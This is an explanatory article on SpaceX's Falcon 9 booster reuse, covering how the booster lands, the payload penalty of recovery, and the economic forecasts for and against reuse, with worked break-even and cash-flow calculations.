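# Falcon 9 reuse: the forecasts of failure and the flight record

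## How Falcon 9 works and what part of it is reused

Falcon 9 is a two-stage orbital rocket that the American company SpaceX designs, builds and flies. Elon Musk founded the company in 2002, and the rocket first flew in June 2010. In December 2015 its first stage landed upright after a launch, using its own engine. SpaceX now lands the first stage on almost every flight and launches the same stages again, some of them dozens of times. No orbital rocket had worked this way before, and at each step engineers, rival launch companies, space agencies and economists gave reasons why the next one would fail or would not pay. Some of SpaceX's own forecasts also proved wrong. Much of the argument was about how the stage comes back and how much the return reduces the payload the rocket can carry.

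### Why there are two stages, and why the lower one is easier to recover

Falcon 9 is 70 metres tall and weighs about 549 tonnes at liftoff, about nine tenths of which is kerosene and liquid oxygen. Its first stage, the booster, burns for about two and a half minutes and carries the rest of the rocket above the thick lower atmosphere. SpaceX's *Falcon User's Guide* (2025), a planning handbook for customers, lists nine Merlin engines on the booster, with eight in a ring around a central one, and a single Merlin adapted for vacuum on the second, or upper, stage. The payload usually rides on top inside the fairing, a nose cone in two halves.

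Rockets have stages because of a piece of arithmetic. A rocket gains speed by throwing exhaust backwards, and with no gravity or air in the way its total gain is

Δv = vₑ ln(m₀ / m₁)

where vₑ is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ the mass with full tanks and m₁ the mass once the propellant is gone. Low orbit takes a gain of roughly 9 km/s, counting what gravity and drag take back on the way up. Empty tanks and idle engines count in m₁ just as the payload does, and because of the logarithm each further kilometre per second multiplies the ratio that the rocket needs.

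Falcon 9's masses show the effect. The booster weighs about 25.6 tonnes empty and holds 396 tonnes of propellant; the upper stage weighs 3.9 tonnes empty and holds 93 tonnes. With a payload of 22.8 tonnes, the most SpaceX quotes, the two stages firing in turn yield about 9.1 km/s. A single stage with the same total structure, propellant and payload, using the booster's engines, would yield about 7.1 km/s, well short of orbit. Most of the difference comes from dropping the empty booster, though the upper stage's engine is also somewhat more efficient.

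The two stages therefore reach very different speeds. *From That Neighborhood Rocket Fan* (2015), a hobbyist's log of the webcast of the first successful landing, records the upper stage accelerating from 5,720 km/h just after separation to 25,991 km/h at shutdown. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so on these readings a kilogram of upper stage in orbit has about twenty times the kinetic energy of a kilogram of booster at separation, and a returning stage has to shed all of its kinetic energy. Height matters much less. Before that launch, SpaceX compared an altitude of 100 km to the starting line of a race, and the kinetic energy to the race itself, in a note copied to a forum as MeteoPT's *Background on Tonight's Launch*.

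The booster falls back from a tall and fairly slow arc. On the same flight, it climbed to about 75 km before turning around, according to Science News' *SpaceX rocket sticks its landing*, and SpaceX's commentators expected it to coast up to about 200 km, as Davis (2015) reported for the Planetary Society. The upper stage ends up in orbit, and to come home whole it would need a heat shield and some means of landing. Every kilogram of that equipment would displace a kilogram of payload. Extra mass on the booster reduces the payload far less because the rocket drops it early. By the equation above, a tonne added to the booster takes only about 0.13 tonnes off the maximum payload. SpaceX at first meant to recover both stages, but it gave up on the upper one because the added weight would have reduced the payload too much. The Space Shuttle, by contrast, did bring back the part that had been in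 orbit.

### The flight back

In the guide's sample timeline for a flight to low orbit, the booster's engines shut down 145 seconds after liftoff. Three seconds later pneumatic pushers force the stages apart, and eight seconds after that the upper stage lights its engine to continue to orbit. The booster is still climbing and heading out to sea. Small thrusters that vent cold nitrogen flip it around so that its engines face the way it is going.

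The booster's next step depends on where it will land. To return to the launch site, it has to cancel its speed away from the coast and then build up speed in the opposite direction. Inverse's *How SpaceX Lands a Falcon 9 Rocket in 6 Steps* describes this maneuver, the boostback burn, which uses three of the booster's nine engines. In December 2015 the burn began about 80 seconds after separation and lasted 30 seconds, according to the webcast log. For a landing at sea, SpaceX can station a ship far downrange, near where the booster would come down anyway, and shorten or skip the boostback burn.

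By the time the booster coasts over the top of its arc and begins to fall, it has unfolded four grid fins near its upper end. Between roughly 70 and 40 km up, it relights three engines for the entry burn. According to a December 2014 SpaceX statement reprinted in *X Marks the Spot* (Cowing, 2014), the burn and atmospheric drag together cut the speed from 1,300 m/s to about 250 m/s. Braking with the engines limits the heating, so the booster doesn't need a capsule's heavy heat shield. The loads are still severe, with a peak deceleration of six times Earth's gravity for a vehicle of about 35 tonnes, according to SpaceX engineer Lars Blackmore (2017) in *Autonomous Precision Landing of Space Rockets*.

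From here the grid fins do most of the steering. They are metal lattices, originally made of aluminium and since 2017 of titanium, which withstands heat better. Each fin turns independently, and together they tilt the falling booster slightly so that the air pushes it sideways towards the target. Blackmore points out that wind is a harder problem for a booster landing on its tail than for a ballistic missile, which comes in too fast for wind to move it much, or an aeroplane, which can correct with its wings. Before adding the fins, SpaceX expected boosters to come down within 10 km of a target, and with them it aimed for 10 metres. Blackmore put the working requirement at 10 metres for a ship and 30 metres for a pad on land, with at least 99 per cent of the possible variations in the flight path ending inside that zone.

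The last step is the landing burn, which in the 2015 flight used only the centre engine and lasted about half a minute. The booster cannot hover, because one Merlin at its lowest throttle setting pushes with a force of about 49 tonnes, on the figures in SpaceX's guide, which is more than the nearly empty booster weighs. It has to reach "zero velocity at exactly zero altitude", in Blackmore's words, and it has no propellant for a second try. It crashes if it is still moving down when it reaches the ground. If it stops too high, it starts to climb again, and the only remedy is to cut the engine and let it drop.

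During the same burn the booster also has to move sideways to correct any error left by the wind. The flight computer has a fraction of a second to work out a path that ends with the booster upright and at rest on the target, within the limits of the engine and the remaining propellant. Engineers solved this problem in one dimension, straight down, in the 1960s. Researchers solved it in three dimensions only in the decade or so before Blackmore wrote, and they did so for Mars, where the air is thin enough to ignore when planning the path. Their method uses convex optimisation, a class of mathematical problems for which a computer is guaranteed to find the best answer in time. SpaceX adapted the method to Earth's atmosphere, which is a hundred times as dense as that of Mars, and runs it on board.

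Four legs fold out just before touchdown, and the booster settles at around 2 m/s. On land it comes down on a concrete pad. The first such pad, Landing Zone 1 at Cape Canaveral, is 9 km from the launch pad. At sea it lands on a drone ship, an uncrewed barge about 91 metres long and, with its side extensions, 52 metres wide. Thrusters hold the ship in place without an anchor. The booster's legs span about 21 metres, so the deck leaves room for an error of only several metres. On a launch in February 2026, the booster landed on its ship a little over eight minutes after liftoff, according to Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX’s Tuesday twilight Falcon 9 rocket launch sends 29 Starlink satellites* (2026). The return to land in 2015 took nearly ten minutes.

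### The payload penalty

The booster saves some propellant for the way down, which leaves less to lift the payload, and its legs and fins add weight. The payload that SpaceX gives up as a result is called the payload penalty, and its size depends on the destination. Low orbit is a few hundred kilometres up. Geostationary transfer orbit (GTO) takes considerably more speed to reach. It is a long ellipse from which a communications satellite climbs, usually with its own engine, to a fixed position about 36,000 km above the equator.

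| Destination | Booster | Largest payload | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low orbit | expendable (flown once, not recovered) | 22.8 t | – |
| Low orbit | lands on a drone ship | 17.5 t | 23% |
| GTO | expendable | 8.3 t | – |
| GTO | lands on a drone ship | 5.5 t | 34% |
| GTO | returns to the launch site | 3.5 t | 58% |

SpaceX advertises the two expendable figures at the top of *Falcon 9*, its web page for the rocket. According to a footnote in *Capabilities & Services*, its 2024 price sheet, they apply to a fully expendable vehicle. (The sheet lists 22,000 kg for low orbit, but the figure in pounds beside it converts to 22,800 kg.) SpaceX's standard price covers a smaller payload of up to 5.5 tonnes to GTO, and Spaceflight Now found the same limit in the 2026 edition. Spaceflight101's *Falcon 9 FT (Falcon 9 v1.2)* gives about 5.5 tonnes as the most the rocket can send to GTO and still land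 its booster on a ship, so SpaceX can expect to recover the booster from a standard-price launch.

According to the rocket equation, a drop in low-orbit payload from 22.8 to 17.5 tonnes corresponds to holding back about 9 per cent of the booster's propellant, ignoring the weight of the legs and fins. The equation also accounts for most of the larger percentage loss of payload to GTO. A drone-ship landing cuts the total mass that reaches orbit, payload and empty upper stage together, by similar shares, 20 per cent for low orbit and 23 per cent for GTO. But the upper stage weighs 3.9 tonnes whatever it carries, so the whole cut comes out of the payload, which is smaller to begin with on GTO flights. Returning to the launch site reduces the payload further because the boostback burn uses extra propellant.

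These figures are maximums, and recovering the booster doesn't affect a payload well below them. When a customer needs the full capacity, SpaceX can leave off the legs and fins and expend the booster. The orbit can also be a compromise. In 2018, Falcon 9 launched Telstar 19V, a 7,075 kg satellite, into a transfer orbit whose high point was well below geostationary altitude, and the satellite climbed the rest of the way itself.

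### The parts that fly again, and the versions of the rocket

The booster comes back whole, with its nine engines, its tanks and the interstage, the hollow section that joins it to the upper stage. SpaceX also recovers the two halves of the fairing, which drop away about three minutes into the flight, once the air is too thin to harm the payload. They come down under parachutes to the sea, where crews pick them up. SpaceX began to re-fly them in late 2019, and by February 2025 used halves had flown on 307 missions, according to its guide. SpaceX does not recover the upper stage, so it has to build a new one, with a new engine, for every launch, which limits how much reuse can save.

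SpaceX has flown the rocket in four main versions:

- v1.0, June 2010 to March 2013. It made five flights, and SpaceX recovered none of the boosters.
- v1.1, September 2013 to January 2016. It had longer tanks and stronger engines, and SpaceX used it for the first controlled descents and the first attempts to land on a ship.
- Full Thrust, from December 2015. Colder and therefore denser propellant gave it more thrust, and it was the first version to land.
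- Block 5, from May 2018. This is the last revision of Full Thrust and the only version still in service, with more thrust, better legs and heat protection that SpaceX changed to speed up refurbishment, the inspection and repair between flights.

On 21 December 2015, a Full Thrust booster landed at Cape Canaveral after launching 11 small communications satellites. collectSPACE (2015) called it the first time that a rocket used to put a payload into orbit had flown itself back to the ground. Until then, sceptics could doubt that a landing was possible. In March 2017, SpaceX launched the SES-10 satellite on a booster that had flown the year before, the first re-flight of its kind. Debate then turned to how often a booster could fly and whether the savings would cover the cost. Boosters reached high flight counts with Block 5. Since 2018, SpaceX has launched more missions on used boosters than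 on new ones. By November 2026, boosters had landed in 659 of 670 attempts, and the most-flown booster had made 37 flights.

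## The case that reuse would not pay

Most of the launch executives and cost analysts who argued against reuse accepted that SpaceX might land a booster, but doubted that landing it would save money. Their positions ranged from saying reuse was impossible, to uneconomic for anyone, to uneconomic for their own companies, to not a priority. If one company made reuse pay, that would refute the claim that it could not pay for anyone, but reuse could still be uneconomic for a company with a dozen launches a year.

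### The Shuttle precedent

When Jean-Marc Astorg joined the French space agency CNES in 1985, reuse had "an extremely negative image" because of the Space Shuttle. By 2018 he was head of the agency's launcher directorate, and he compared the Shuttle's planned and actual figures in a talk in Paris that May. According to Astorg (2018), in *CNES director of launchers talks reusable rockets*, the Shuttle was supposed to cost $30 million a launch and fly once a week, but it ended up costing around $1 billion a launch and flying six times a year. That works out to about $1.6 billion a year planned and $6 billion actual. The programme therefore cost roughly four times as much to run as promised, before any allowance for inflation, and flew about a ninth as often. The low launch rate raised the cost per flight more than the overspending did.

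In April 2014 Dan Dumbacher, a senior manager of exploration systems at NASA, said that the agency had tried to make the Shuttle's main engines last 55 flights. The work took a great deal of time and money, and for some parts it never fully succeeded. "We are not as smart as we think we are," he said. De Selding (2016) returned to the remark in *SpaceX's Reusable Falcon 9*, after SpaceX had landed two boosters, and noted that Dumbacher's concern was the cost of refurbishment and had little to do with landing. Technicians also took the Shuttle's engines out between flights, but this is poor evidence of wear for sceptics to cite. According to the National Academies, checking the engines in place got in the way of other work on the vehicle, and removing them allowed both jobs to be done at once.

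Later American projects did not get as far as the Shuttle. Richard Webb, a cost analyst who had worked on the Shuttle, the Atlas rocket and a planned reusable vehicle called VentureStar, reviewed them in *Is It Worth It?* (Webb, 2016). According to the figures he collected, the National Aerospace Plane cost $3 billion to $5 billion and the X-33, VentureStar's demonstrator, cost about $1 billion. Neither vehicle flew. In *Economic Model of Reusable vs. Expendable Launch Vehicles*, Wertz (2000) had already complained that people took the savings from reuse as "an element of faith". He cited the Shuttle as a warning because its backers had sold it to Congress as a way to cut launch costs dramatically.

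Even some sceptics thought the Shuttle was a weak guide to Falcon 9. Webb considered it a bad argument for either side. The Shuttle carried crews, launched and retrieved satellites, and served as a temporary space station. Astorg called Falcon 9 fundamentally different because SpaceX reuses only the booster, which he estimated accounts for half the rocket's cost.

The doubt about refurbishment did carry over. Kirk Pysher was president of International Launch Services (ILS), which sells launches on Russia's Proton rocket. At the Satellite 2016 conference, he said that the main engine of another Russian rocket, Angara, was designed for up to five uses (Via Satellite 2016). He thought the problem was recovering the hardware, refurbishing it and returning it to the pad repeatedly with confidence that it would work, not demonstrating that it could be reused. In March 2016 nobody could answer him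 from experience, because no Falcon 9 booster had yet flown twice.

### The idle factory

A rocket company has to pay for its factory's staff, tooling and suppliers even when it builds few rockets, so each rocket costs more when it builds fewer. Reuse reduces the number it needs to build. An expendable Falcon 9 uses up ten engines per launch. If every booster flies ten times, each launch uses up the single upper-stage engine and, on average, nine tenths of a booster engine. A company with 12 launches a year then needs about 23 new engines instead of 120. It would have to launch 63 times a year to keep its engine line as busy as before.

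Stéphane Israël, chief executive of Arianespace, the European company that sells Ariane launches, based his case on this problem. In January 2016 he said that reuse pays only if the launcher flies many times, and that neither the commercial market nor European government missions offered enough flights. On 23 April, at Europe's launch site in French Guiana, he said that, according to European assessments, a partly reusable rocket had to launch 35 to 40 times a year to bring its full benefit, de Selding reported. At that rate, a company could fly reused hardware and still maintain a sizeable production plant. Ariane 6, then in development, was to fly about a third as often from 2023, with seven commercial launches and five for European governments each year.

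He claimed that reuse would be uneconomic for Europe, which did not rule out success for SpaceX. European officials feared that SpaceX would learn to refurbish boosters cheaply. It would then need still more launches to make reuse worthwhile, and would look for them in the international market, where Arianespace earned most of its revenue.

Alain Charmeau, who ran Ariane's manufacturer, ArianeGroup, from 2014 to 2018, made the same point to the German magazine *Der Spiegel* in 2018. He said that if Europe had ten guaranteed launches a year and a rocket that could fly ten times, it would build one rocket a year, and he could not send his teams home until it was time to build the next. In the same interview he gave target prices of €70 million (about $82 million) for the smaller version of Ariane 6 and €115 million for the larger, according to Advanced Television's *Arianespace complains over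 SpaceX “low prices”*. SpaceX was then charging $62 million to $65 million for a Falcon 9. Charmeau expected Ariane 6 to be more expensive than its rival but defended it, in part because Europe wanted its own launcher whatever the price. Europe had learned the value of having its own launcher in the 1970s, when the United States agreed to launch Europe's Symphonie communications satellite only on condition that nobody used it commercially.

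Astorg argued that reuse also adds a cost, because a company that stops building first stages closes the factory and has to reopen it at enormous expense if it ever needs another one. He therefore thought it important to use the same engine on both stages, as SpaceX does, so that building upper stages keeps the engine production line running.

Europe sought to cut costs another way, by building more of the same part. Israël told the Satellite 2016 audience that Ariane 6 would cost 40 to 50 per cent less than Ariane 5, partly because its makers would build one type of solid-fuel motor at a high rate. Ariane 6 carries two or four of these motors at its sides, and the small Vega C rocket uses one as its first stage. Charmeau (2019), in *Où va la filière des lanceurs européens ?*, expected to be able to build 35 of the motors a year, with large economies of scale. He did not rule out reusable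 technology in later versions if the market required it. Some newcomers also preferred high-volume production. Tom Markusic, head of the American start-up Firefly, told Via Satellite (2018) that the biggest savings would come from getting rockets "rolling down the assembly line".

Israël's threshold is the number of launches a whole fleet must make in a year, whereas the break-even flight count is the number of flights each booster must make before reuse becomes cheaper than building new ones. Israël's threshold also applies to the full benefit of reuse, so a company below it might still save something. Astorg accepted Israël's premise about factories and assumed the same small European market, but he thought Europe could still save money. He proposed recovering first stages only on missions to low orbit, flying each one a few times, and expending the rocket on flights to geostationary orbit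 or beyond. He expected this to keep the factory reasonably busy and cut costs by 30 per cent. He considered the plan worthwhile even in the market of 2018, and necessary if the market soared.

### Webb's cash-flow model

Webb asked how many flights a year would justify an investor's money. He used a discounted-cash-flow analysis, which companies commonly use to choose between projects. A dollar earned in five years is worth less than a dollar today, because the investor could invest today's dollar in the meantime. The analysis therefore divides each sum by (1 + r)ⁿ, where n is the number of years until the company spends or receives it and r is the hurdle rate, the yearly return that investors require. The total of the discounted sums, with spending counted as negative, is the net present value. If it is positive, the project is worth the investment. The hurdle rates Webb encountered were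 typically 20 to 30 per cent, and sometimes higher.

Webb's example covers ten years: five of development, with no income, and five of operation. Each launch sells for $80 million and costs the company $60 million or $68 million, for a profit of $20 million or $12 million. Development costs between $500 million and $2 billion. With the cheapest development, the lower hurdle rate and the higher profit, Webb found that the system must fly 15 to 18 times a year. With the least favorable values for all three, it must fly more than 100 times a year.

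Webb does not state how he spread the development spending over the five years, and the result depends on it. Suppose that the company spends the same amount in each year and then flies equally often in each of the five years of operation. Each year's spending then has a matching year of profit exactly five years later, and the net present value comes to zero when

N = (I / 5) × (1 + r)⁵ / m

where N is the number of flights a year, I the total investment and m the profit per flight. In the most favourable case, with $100 million of spending a year, this is 100 × 2.49 / 20, or about 12 flights a year. In the least favourable it is 400 × 3.71 / 12, or about 124. The table gives the flights needed each year on this assumption, with undiscounted figures for comparison.

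| Hurdle rate | Profit per flight | $0.5bn investment | $1bn investment | $2bn investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | $20M | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| none | $12M | 8 | 17 | 33 |
| 20% | $20M | 12 | 25 | 50 |
| 20% | $12M | 21 | 41 | 83 |
| 30% | $20M | 19 | 37 | 74 |
| 30% | $12M | 31 | 62 | 124 |

If the company instead spends all the money in the first year, the two extremes rise to about 17 and 195. Webb's lower figure is 15 to 18, so he seems to have assumed that most of the spending would come early.

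The factor (1 + r)⁵ makes such an analysis unfavourable to reuse, because a reusable rocket needs more development than an expendable one and the company pays for that work years before the first saving. At a hurdle rate of 20 per cent, a dollar of profit offsets only 40 cents of spending from five years before, and at 30 per cent only 27 cents. The cheapest system in the table would earn back its cost with five flights a year, but it needs 12 to meet the 20 per cent rate and 19 to meet the 30 per cent rate.

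In 2015 the busiest rocket family, one of China's Long March series, made 17 flights, and Falcon 9 made seven. Even on the most favourable assumptions, a new reusable system would have had to match the market leader from its first year of service, on a development budget that Webb associated with prototypes.

The model is weak evidence against reuse, because its formula applies equally to expendable rockets. An expendable rocket with the same development bill, price and profit would need just as many flights. Reuse should change the profit as well as the development bill, but Webb held the profit at 15 or 25 per cent of the price. If reuse cut the cost of a launch to $40 million and the price stayed at $80 million, the most favourable case would need only six flights a year. The model also assumes five years without income, which does not fit Falcon 9, because SpaceX was already selling launches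 when it began trying to recover boosters. As Astorg pointed out, a booster that returns on its own engines can practise landing on a paid flight, after it has done its work for the customer. SpaceX therefore had to recoup only the extra cost of reuse, and could earn income before reuse worked.

Webb had further objections, which concern the fleet once it is flying. The most serious was loss. If a booster has a chance p of failing at each recovery and its makers design it for n flights, the average number of flights it makes is

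(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) / p

If a booster has a 5 per cent chance of being lost on each flight, it will make about 20 flights on average, whether it is designed for 100, 200 or 500. Money spent on a long design life is wasted unless the landings are reliable, and at the time SpaceX had failed in five of its 11 landing attempts.

The VentureStar team also found that investors would insist on insuring the vehicle itself, but that the perceived risk ruled out buying a policy. It planned to build a second vehicle instead, which meant paying for more capacity than its customers needed. A small, long-lived fleet also orders few spare parts. Their price rises, suppliers may dwindle to one, and the designs become obsolete, which became an expensive problem for the Shuttle.

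### Demand, and the exception for a company with its own satellites

If reuse pays only at a high launch rate, it depends on demand for those launches, and few in the industry expected lower prices to create new customers. When the Satellite 2014 conference met in Washington that March, the main commercial business was launching 20 to 25 communications satellites a year to geostationary orbit. Phil Slack, then president of ILS, expected that number to hold steady. Sergey Gugkaev, head of Sea Launch, which relied entirely on commercial launches, called the market flat. Barry Matsumori of SpaceX was the only panellist who thought lower prices would bring more launches, according to The Space Review's *Reusability and other issues facing the launch industry* (2014).

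This disagreement is about what economists call the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one per cent. Webb quoted a 2005 study from George Washington University that put it at 0.5 for launches to geostationary transfer orbit. At that elasticity, a 30 per cent price cut brings 15 per cent more launches, and the company's revenue falls by about a fifth. The company would earn more by leaving the price alone and keeping the savings from reuse, but then it would not get the extra flights needed to make reuse pay. The study found an elasticity above 1 for lighter rockets to low orbit, so lower prices would raise revenue there, though it did not forecast many more customers.

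Astorg also pointed out that the price of reaching transfer orbit had dropped from €20,000 to €10,000 per kilogram with little effect on demand, and he was not sure that €5,000 would do much more. His figures are hard to interpret, though, because something other than price was also affecting demand. The commercial market had shrunk from about 30 satellites a year to 17, which Astorg attributed to operators postponing orders until they could see how the planned constellations of hundreds or thousands of small satellites would affect their business.

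In Webb's long experience, no set of assumptions that decision-makers found reasonable had favoured investment in reuse, "with one recent exception" based on those constellations. A company that builds both rockets and a large constellation can launch its own satellites at cost. Webb called the constellation an anchor tenant, meaning a customer whose flights the company can count on. It still needs launches after it is complete because its satellites wear out. He listed constellation plans by Boeing, by OneWeb, and by SpaceX with Google and Fidelity. He also expected such companies to tolerate more risk, since they are typically private and may build rockets for reasons other than a return on the launch business.

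In March 2016 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, also gave a possible constellation as a reason the company needed rapid reuse. But two years later Astorg said the new constellations might fail as those of the 1990s had, and then the market would certainly not grow tenfold. According to Spaceflight Now, by 5 September 2026 SpaceX had launched 80 missions that year for its own constellation, Starlink, twice the upper end of Israël's threshold. In the case Webb excepted, however, the profit has to come from the satellites, because a company that launches for itself at cost makes none on the flight.

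### From "a dream" to "not a priority"

Richard Bowles, who ran Arianespace's office in Singapore, came nearest to calling reuse impossible. At an industry forum there in June 2013, he called both reuse and the very low launch prices SpaceX was talking about "a dream". His remark was more a rival's jibe than an engineering judgement.

The broadest economic claim is attributed to Stephen Book, a respected American cost analyst. Webb quotes a 2012 issue of the magazine *Parametric World*, which said a study had shown that there is "no scenario" in which reusable launch vehicles cost less than expendable ones. The *Collected Works of Dr. Stephen A. Book*, a list kept by the cost estimators' professional association, ICEAA, dates the study to a conference in January 1999, three years before Musk founded SpaceX. The study's subtitle is about whether to spend more at the start on a highly reliable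 vehicle or spend later on replacements. Webb also raised this problem of losses.

The reusable rockets proposed in 1999 were very different from Falcon 9. VentureStar and Roton were both meant to reach orbit in a single stage and come back whole. MIT Technology Review's *Reusable Rockets Get Ready* (1999) described Roton, a cone-shaped vehicle, as almost ready for test flights in the atmosphere. A cost model covers only the designs and prices its author puts into it, so Book's result is weak evidence about a rocket that recovers its booster and throws the rest away.

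Other analysts reached a different view before SpaceX had landed a booster. The National Academies' *Reusable Booster System* (2012), a study of a winged booster for the US Air Force, found that discarded hardware made up about 70 per cent of the recurring cost of the expendable rockets it examined, ranging from about 55 per cent for Titan IV to 85 per cent for Delta II. Reusing that hardware could fail to pay in every scenario only if the costs of development, refurbishment and losses always used up the saving.

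John Shannon, who managed the Space Launch System (SLS) at Boeing, objected to reuse only for deep-space missions. SLS is NASA's heavy rocket for sending crews and cargo towards the Moon, and on its first flights it was to throw away engines that had flown several times on the Shuttle. Shannon defended this in the autumn of 2018, in remarks reported by The Space Review's *Debating reusability*. He accepted the payload penalty of reuse for many missions, but said that for deep space the mass a rocket can deliver is "really at a premium". Boeing was then working hard to find one or two extra tons for a later version. Falcon 9's performance partly supports his argument, since its payload penalty is larger for geostationary transfer orbit than for low orbit, and its success with satellites in low orbit does not refute it.

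The 2014 panelists were mostly indifferent to reuse. Israël said that Arianespace was looking at it, but not as a major priority for Ariane 5 or Ariane 6. Slack said that nobody would refuse a reusable rocket, but that for the next ten years, except for Falcon, "I don't think any of us will look at this." He was forecasting what SpaceX's competitors would do, and he left open whether SpaceX would succeed.

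Jan Wörner, director general of the European Space Agency (ESA), was undecided in October 2018, when SpaceX had landed boosters 30 times and re-flown more than a dozen. He said reuse was fine ecologically, but "from an economic point of view, I don't know." He compared rockets to water bottles, some of which are refilled and others recycled. He hoped for something more disruptive, such as winged vehicles or air-breathing engines. Since SpaceX did not publish its accounts, outsiders had good reason to be unsure about the savings. Seven years later, his successor, Josef Aschbacher, said Europe had to "catch up" and bring a reusable launcher to market fairly quickly, SpaceDaily reported.

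## The case that reuse would pay

Hans Koenigsmann, SpaceX's vice president for build and flight reliability, defended reuse at the International Astronautical Congress in Bremen in October 2018, the same month Wörner said he did not know whether it made economic sense. Koenigsmann had also attended the congress in Bremen in 2003, with Musk and Shotwell, when he recalled that the company "got no attention at all". SpaceX was already looking for ways to recover the first stage of Falcon 1, its first small rocket, by parachute.

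### Hardware, inspection and launch rate

Koenigsmann began by saying that a Falcon 9 cost about $50 million and that he could not think of anything else in transport at that price that people used only once, The Space Review reported. Musk had made a similar argument in September 2011, when he presented the plan to land the rocket. He said a Falcon 9 cost $50 million to $60 million and its propellant about $200,000, according to *SpaceX unveils flyback Falcon rocket reusability plan* (Harwood, 2011). Propellant was therefore less than half a per cent of the rocket's cost.

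The booster is the easiest part of the rocket to recover, and it also accounts for most of the cost of a launch. In 2018 Musk attributed 60 per cent of the cost to the booster, 20 per cent to the upper stage, 10 per cent to the fairing and 10 per cent to the launch itself, according to Inverse's *SpaceX*. In 2013 he had put the booster's share at 75 per cent.

Koenigsmann accepted that reusing an expensive booster would save money only if SpaceX could recover and refurbish it for less than the price of a new one. Engineers at United Launch Alliance (ULA), SpaceX's main rival for US government launches, had a further objection. *Performance Efficient Launch Vehicle Recovery and Reuse*, a 2016 paper by Reed, Ragab and colleagues from ULA and NASA, granted that nobody would throw away a delivery van after each delivery. But it found that the payload penalty mattered more than the cost of recovery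 and refurbishment.

Koenigsmann's second argument, drawn from his own job, was that "reliability benefits tremendously from reusability," because engineers can inspect a booster that comes back. An expendable booster leaves them only the measurements it sent by radio. He said the engines had held up surprisingly well and that SpaceX had used what it learned from returned boosters to design Block 5. Bob Smith, then chief executive of Jeff Bezos's rocket company Blue Origin, also linked reuse to reliability in Via Satellite's *Calculating the Economics of Reusable Launch Vehicles*. He argued that a reusable rocket costs more to design and build, so each failure costs more. Blue Origin's New Glenn had to fly at least 25 times to meet the company's targets. In Smith's argument, reliability is both a benefit of reuse and a condition for it to pay, which is close to Webb's point about losses.

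Koenigsmann thought the higher launch rate mattered more than the savings. SpaceX had launched 17 times in 2018 by early October, and he called the higher rate "the enabling part" of reuse. In March 2020 Shotwell said that SpaceX had not needed to increase booster production as much as it once expected, according to Aviation Week's *Price of Reusability*. Peter Beck, head of the small-rocket company Rocket Lab, had long ruled out reuse but changed his mind in 2019 because he also wanted to launch more often. His factory built about one rocket every 30 days, and he wanted one a week.

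This reverses the idle-factory argument. Israël and Charmeau assumed a fixed number of launches, so reuse would take work away from the factory. At SpaceX and Rocket Lab, the factory limited the number of launches, and reuse raised that limit. Which description fits a company depends on whether it has more customers than rockets. SpaceX had more customers than rockets in early 2014. It had launched three Falcon 9s the year before, and it planned to launch ten that year and 15 the next.

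### Whether cheap launches would find buyers

The argument about demand was the most speculative. Matsumori, SpaceX's head of commercial sales, expected lower prices to bring more launches, but in March 2014 he was still asking how far the cost per kilogram had to fall before "there might be some elasticity in the market". That is compatible with the low elasticity Webb quoted for launches to geostationary transfer orbit. A study of buyers at $60 million a launch is weak evidence of who would buy at $10 million, and in 2014 nobody had sold an orbital launch of that size for $10 million.

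Even some enthusiasts doubted that existing customers would respond to lower prices. The Space Review's *A new price point to orbit*, from the same month, predicted that much cheaper launches would probably not transform a market of 10 to 20 commercial satellites a year. Its author looked instead to the settlement of Earth orbit, the Moon and Mars.

SpaceX could still profit from reuse without elastic demand if it kept the savings. In early 2016 The Space Review's *Increasing the profit ratio* estimated that a Falcon 9 whose booster flew ten times would cost $20.8 million to launch, against a list price of about $62 million. Its author saw little reason for SpaceX to charge less than the market would bear until a second company could match its costs. Koenigsmann hoped that prices would fall but did not know when. SpaceX had developed reuse with its own money, and Musk said in March 2017 that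 it had spent "probably at least a billion dollars", according to The Space Review's *Now to make it pay off*. He warned that prices could not fall as far as costs until the company had earned that money back.

### The break-even flight count

The usual measure of whether reuse pays is the cost per kilogram to orbit, which takes account of the payload penalty. Let an expendable launch cost 1, and let b be the booster's share of that cost. The remainder, 1 − b, covers the upper stage, the fairing and launch operations, and the company pays it again on every flight. If each booster makes n flights, each flight bears b/n of the cost of building it. Recovery and refurbishment add r per flight. If the rocket carries a fraction k of its expendable payload, its cost per kilogram relative to an expendable launch is

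(b/n + r + 1 − b) / k

Reuse is cheaper when this is below 1. Setting it equal to 1 and solving for n gives the break-even flight count:

n = b / (k + b − 1 − r)

For Falcon 9, Musk's 2018 breakdown gives b = 0.6. The payloads to low orbit with and without a drone-ship landing give k = 17.5/22.8, or about 0.77. The table uses an assumed r of 0.06, a tenth of the cost of a booster. On a $50 million rocket that is $3 million, the refurbishment cost Shotwell quoted in March 2016.

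| Flights per booster | Relative cost per launch | Relative cost per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.06 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| no limit | 0.46 | 0.60 |

On these values reuse breaks even at the second flight, and most of the saving comes by the tenth.

The result is sensitive to the cost of refurbishment, so Dumbacher and Pysher were right to concentrate on it. If refurbishing a booster cost half as much as building a new one (r = 0.3), reuse would break even at about nine flights. Shotwell said in April 2017 that refurbishing the first re-flown booster had cost "substantially less than half" as much as building a new one, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Refurbished SpaceX Booster Less Than Half the Cost of New Rocket*.

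Break-even also depends on the destination. For geostationary transfer orbit with a drone-ship landing, k is 0.66 and reuse breaks even at three flights. If the booster returns to the launch site, k is 0.42 and reuse never pays by this measure. Reuse can pay only if the share of payload lost, 1 − k, is smaller than b − r, the largest share of cost that reuse can save.

Ignoring the payload lost to reuse makes reuse look better than it is. In *The Recent Large Reduction in Space Launch Cost*, Jones (2018) divided Falcon 9's $62 million list price by its expendable payload of 22.8 tonnes and got $2,720 per kilogram. The rocket can carry only 17.5 tonnes when its booster lands on a ship, which raises the figure to about $3,540 per kilogram at the same list price.

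But cost per kilogram is a poor measure for a satellite light enough to launch whether or not the booster is recovered. Its owner loses nothing when the booster lands, so the relevant figure is the cost per launch, which is 24 per cent lower even if each booster flies only twice. Reed and colleagues replied by comparing a rocket with propellant to spare to a truck that its operator has failed to fill. That criticism is fair when the operator can add cargo, as SpaceX can with its own small satellites, but it is weaker when the owner of a communications satellite has bought the whole rocket.

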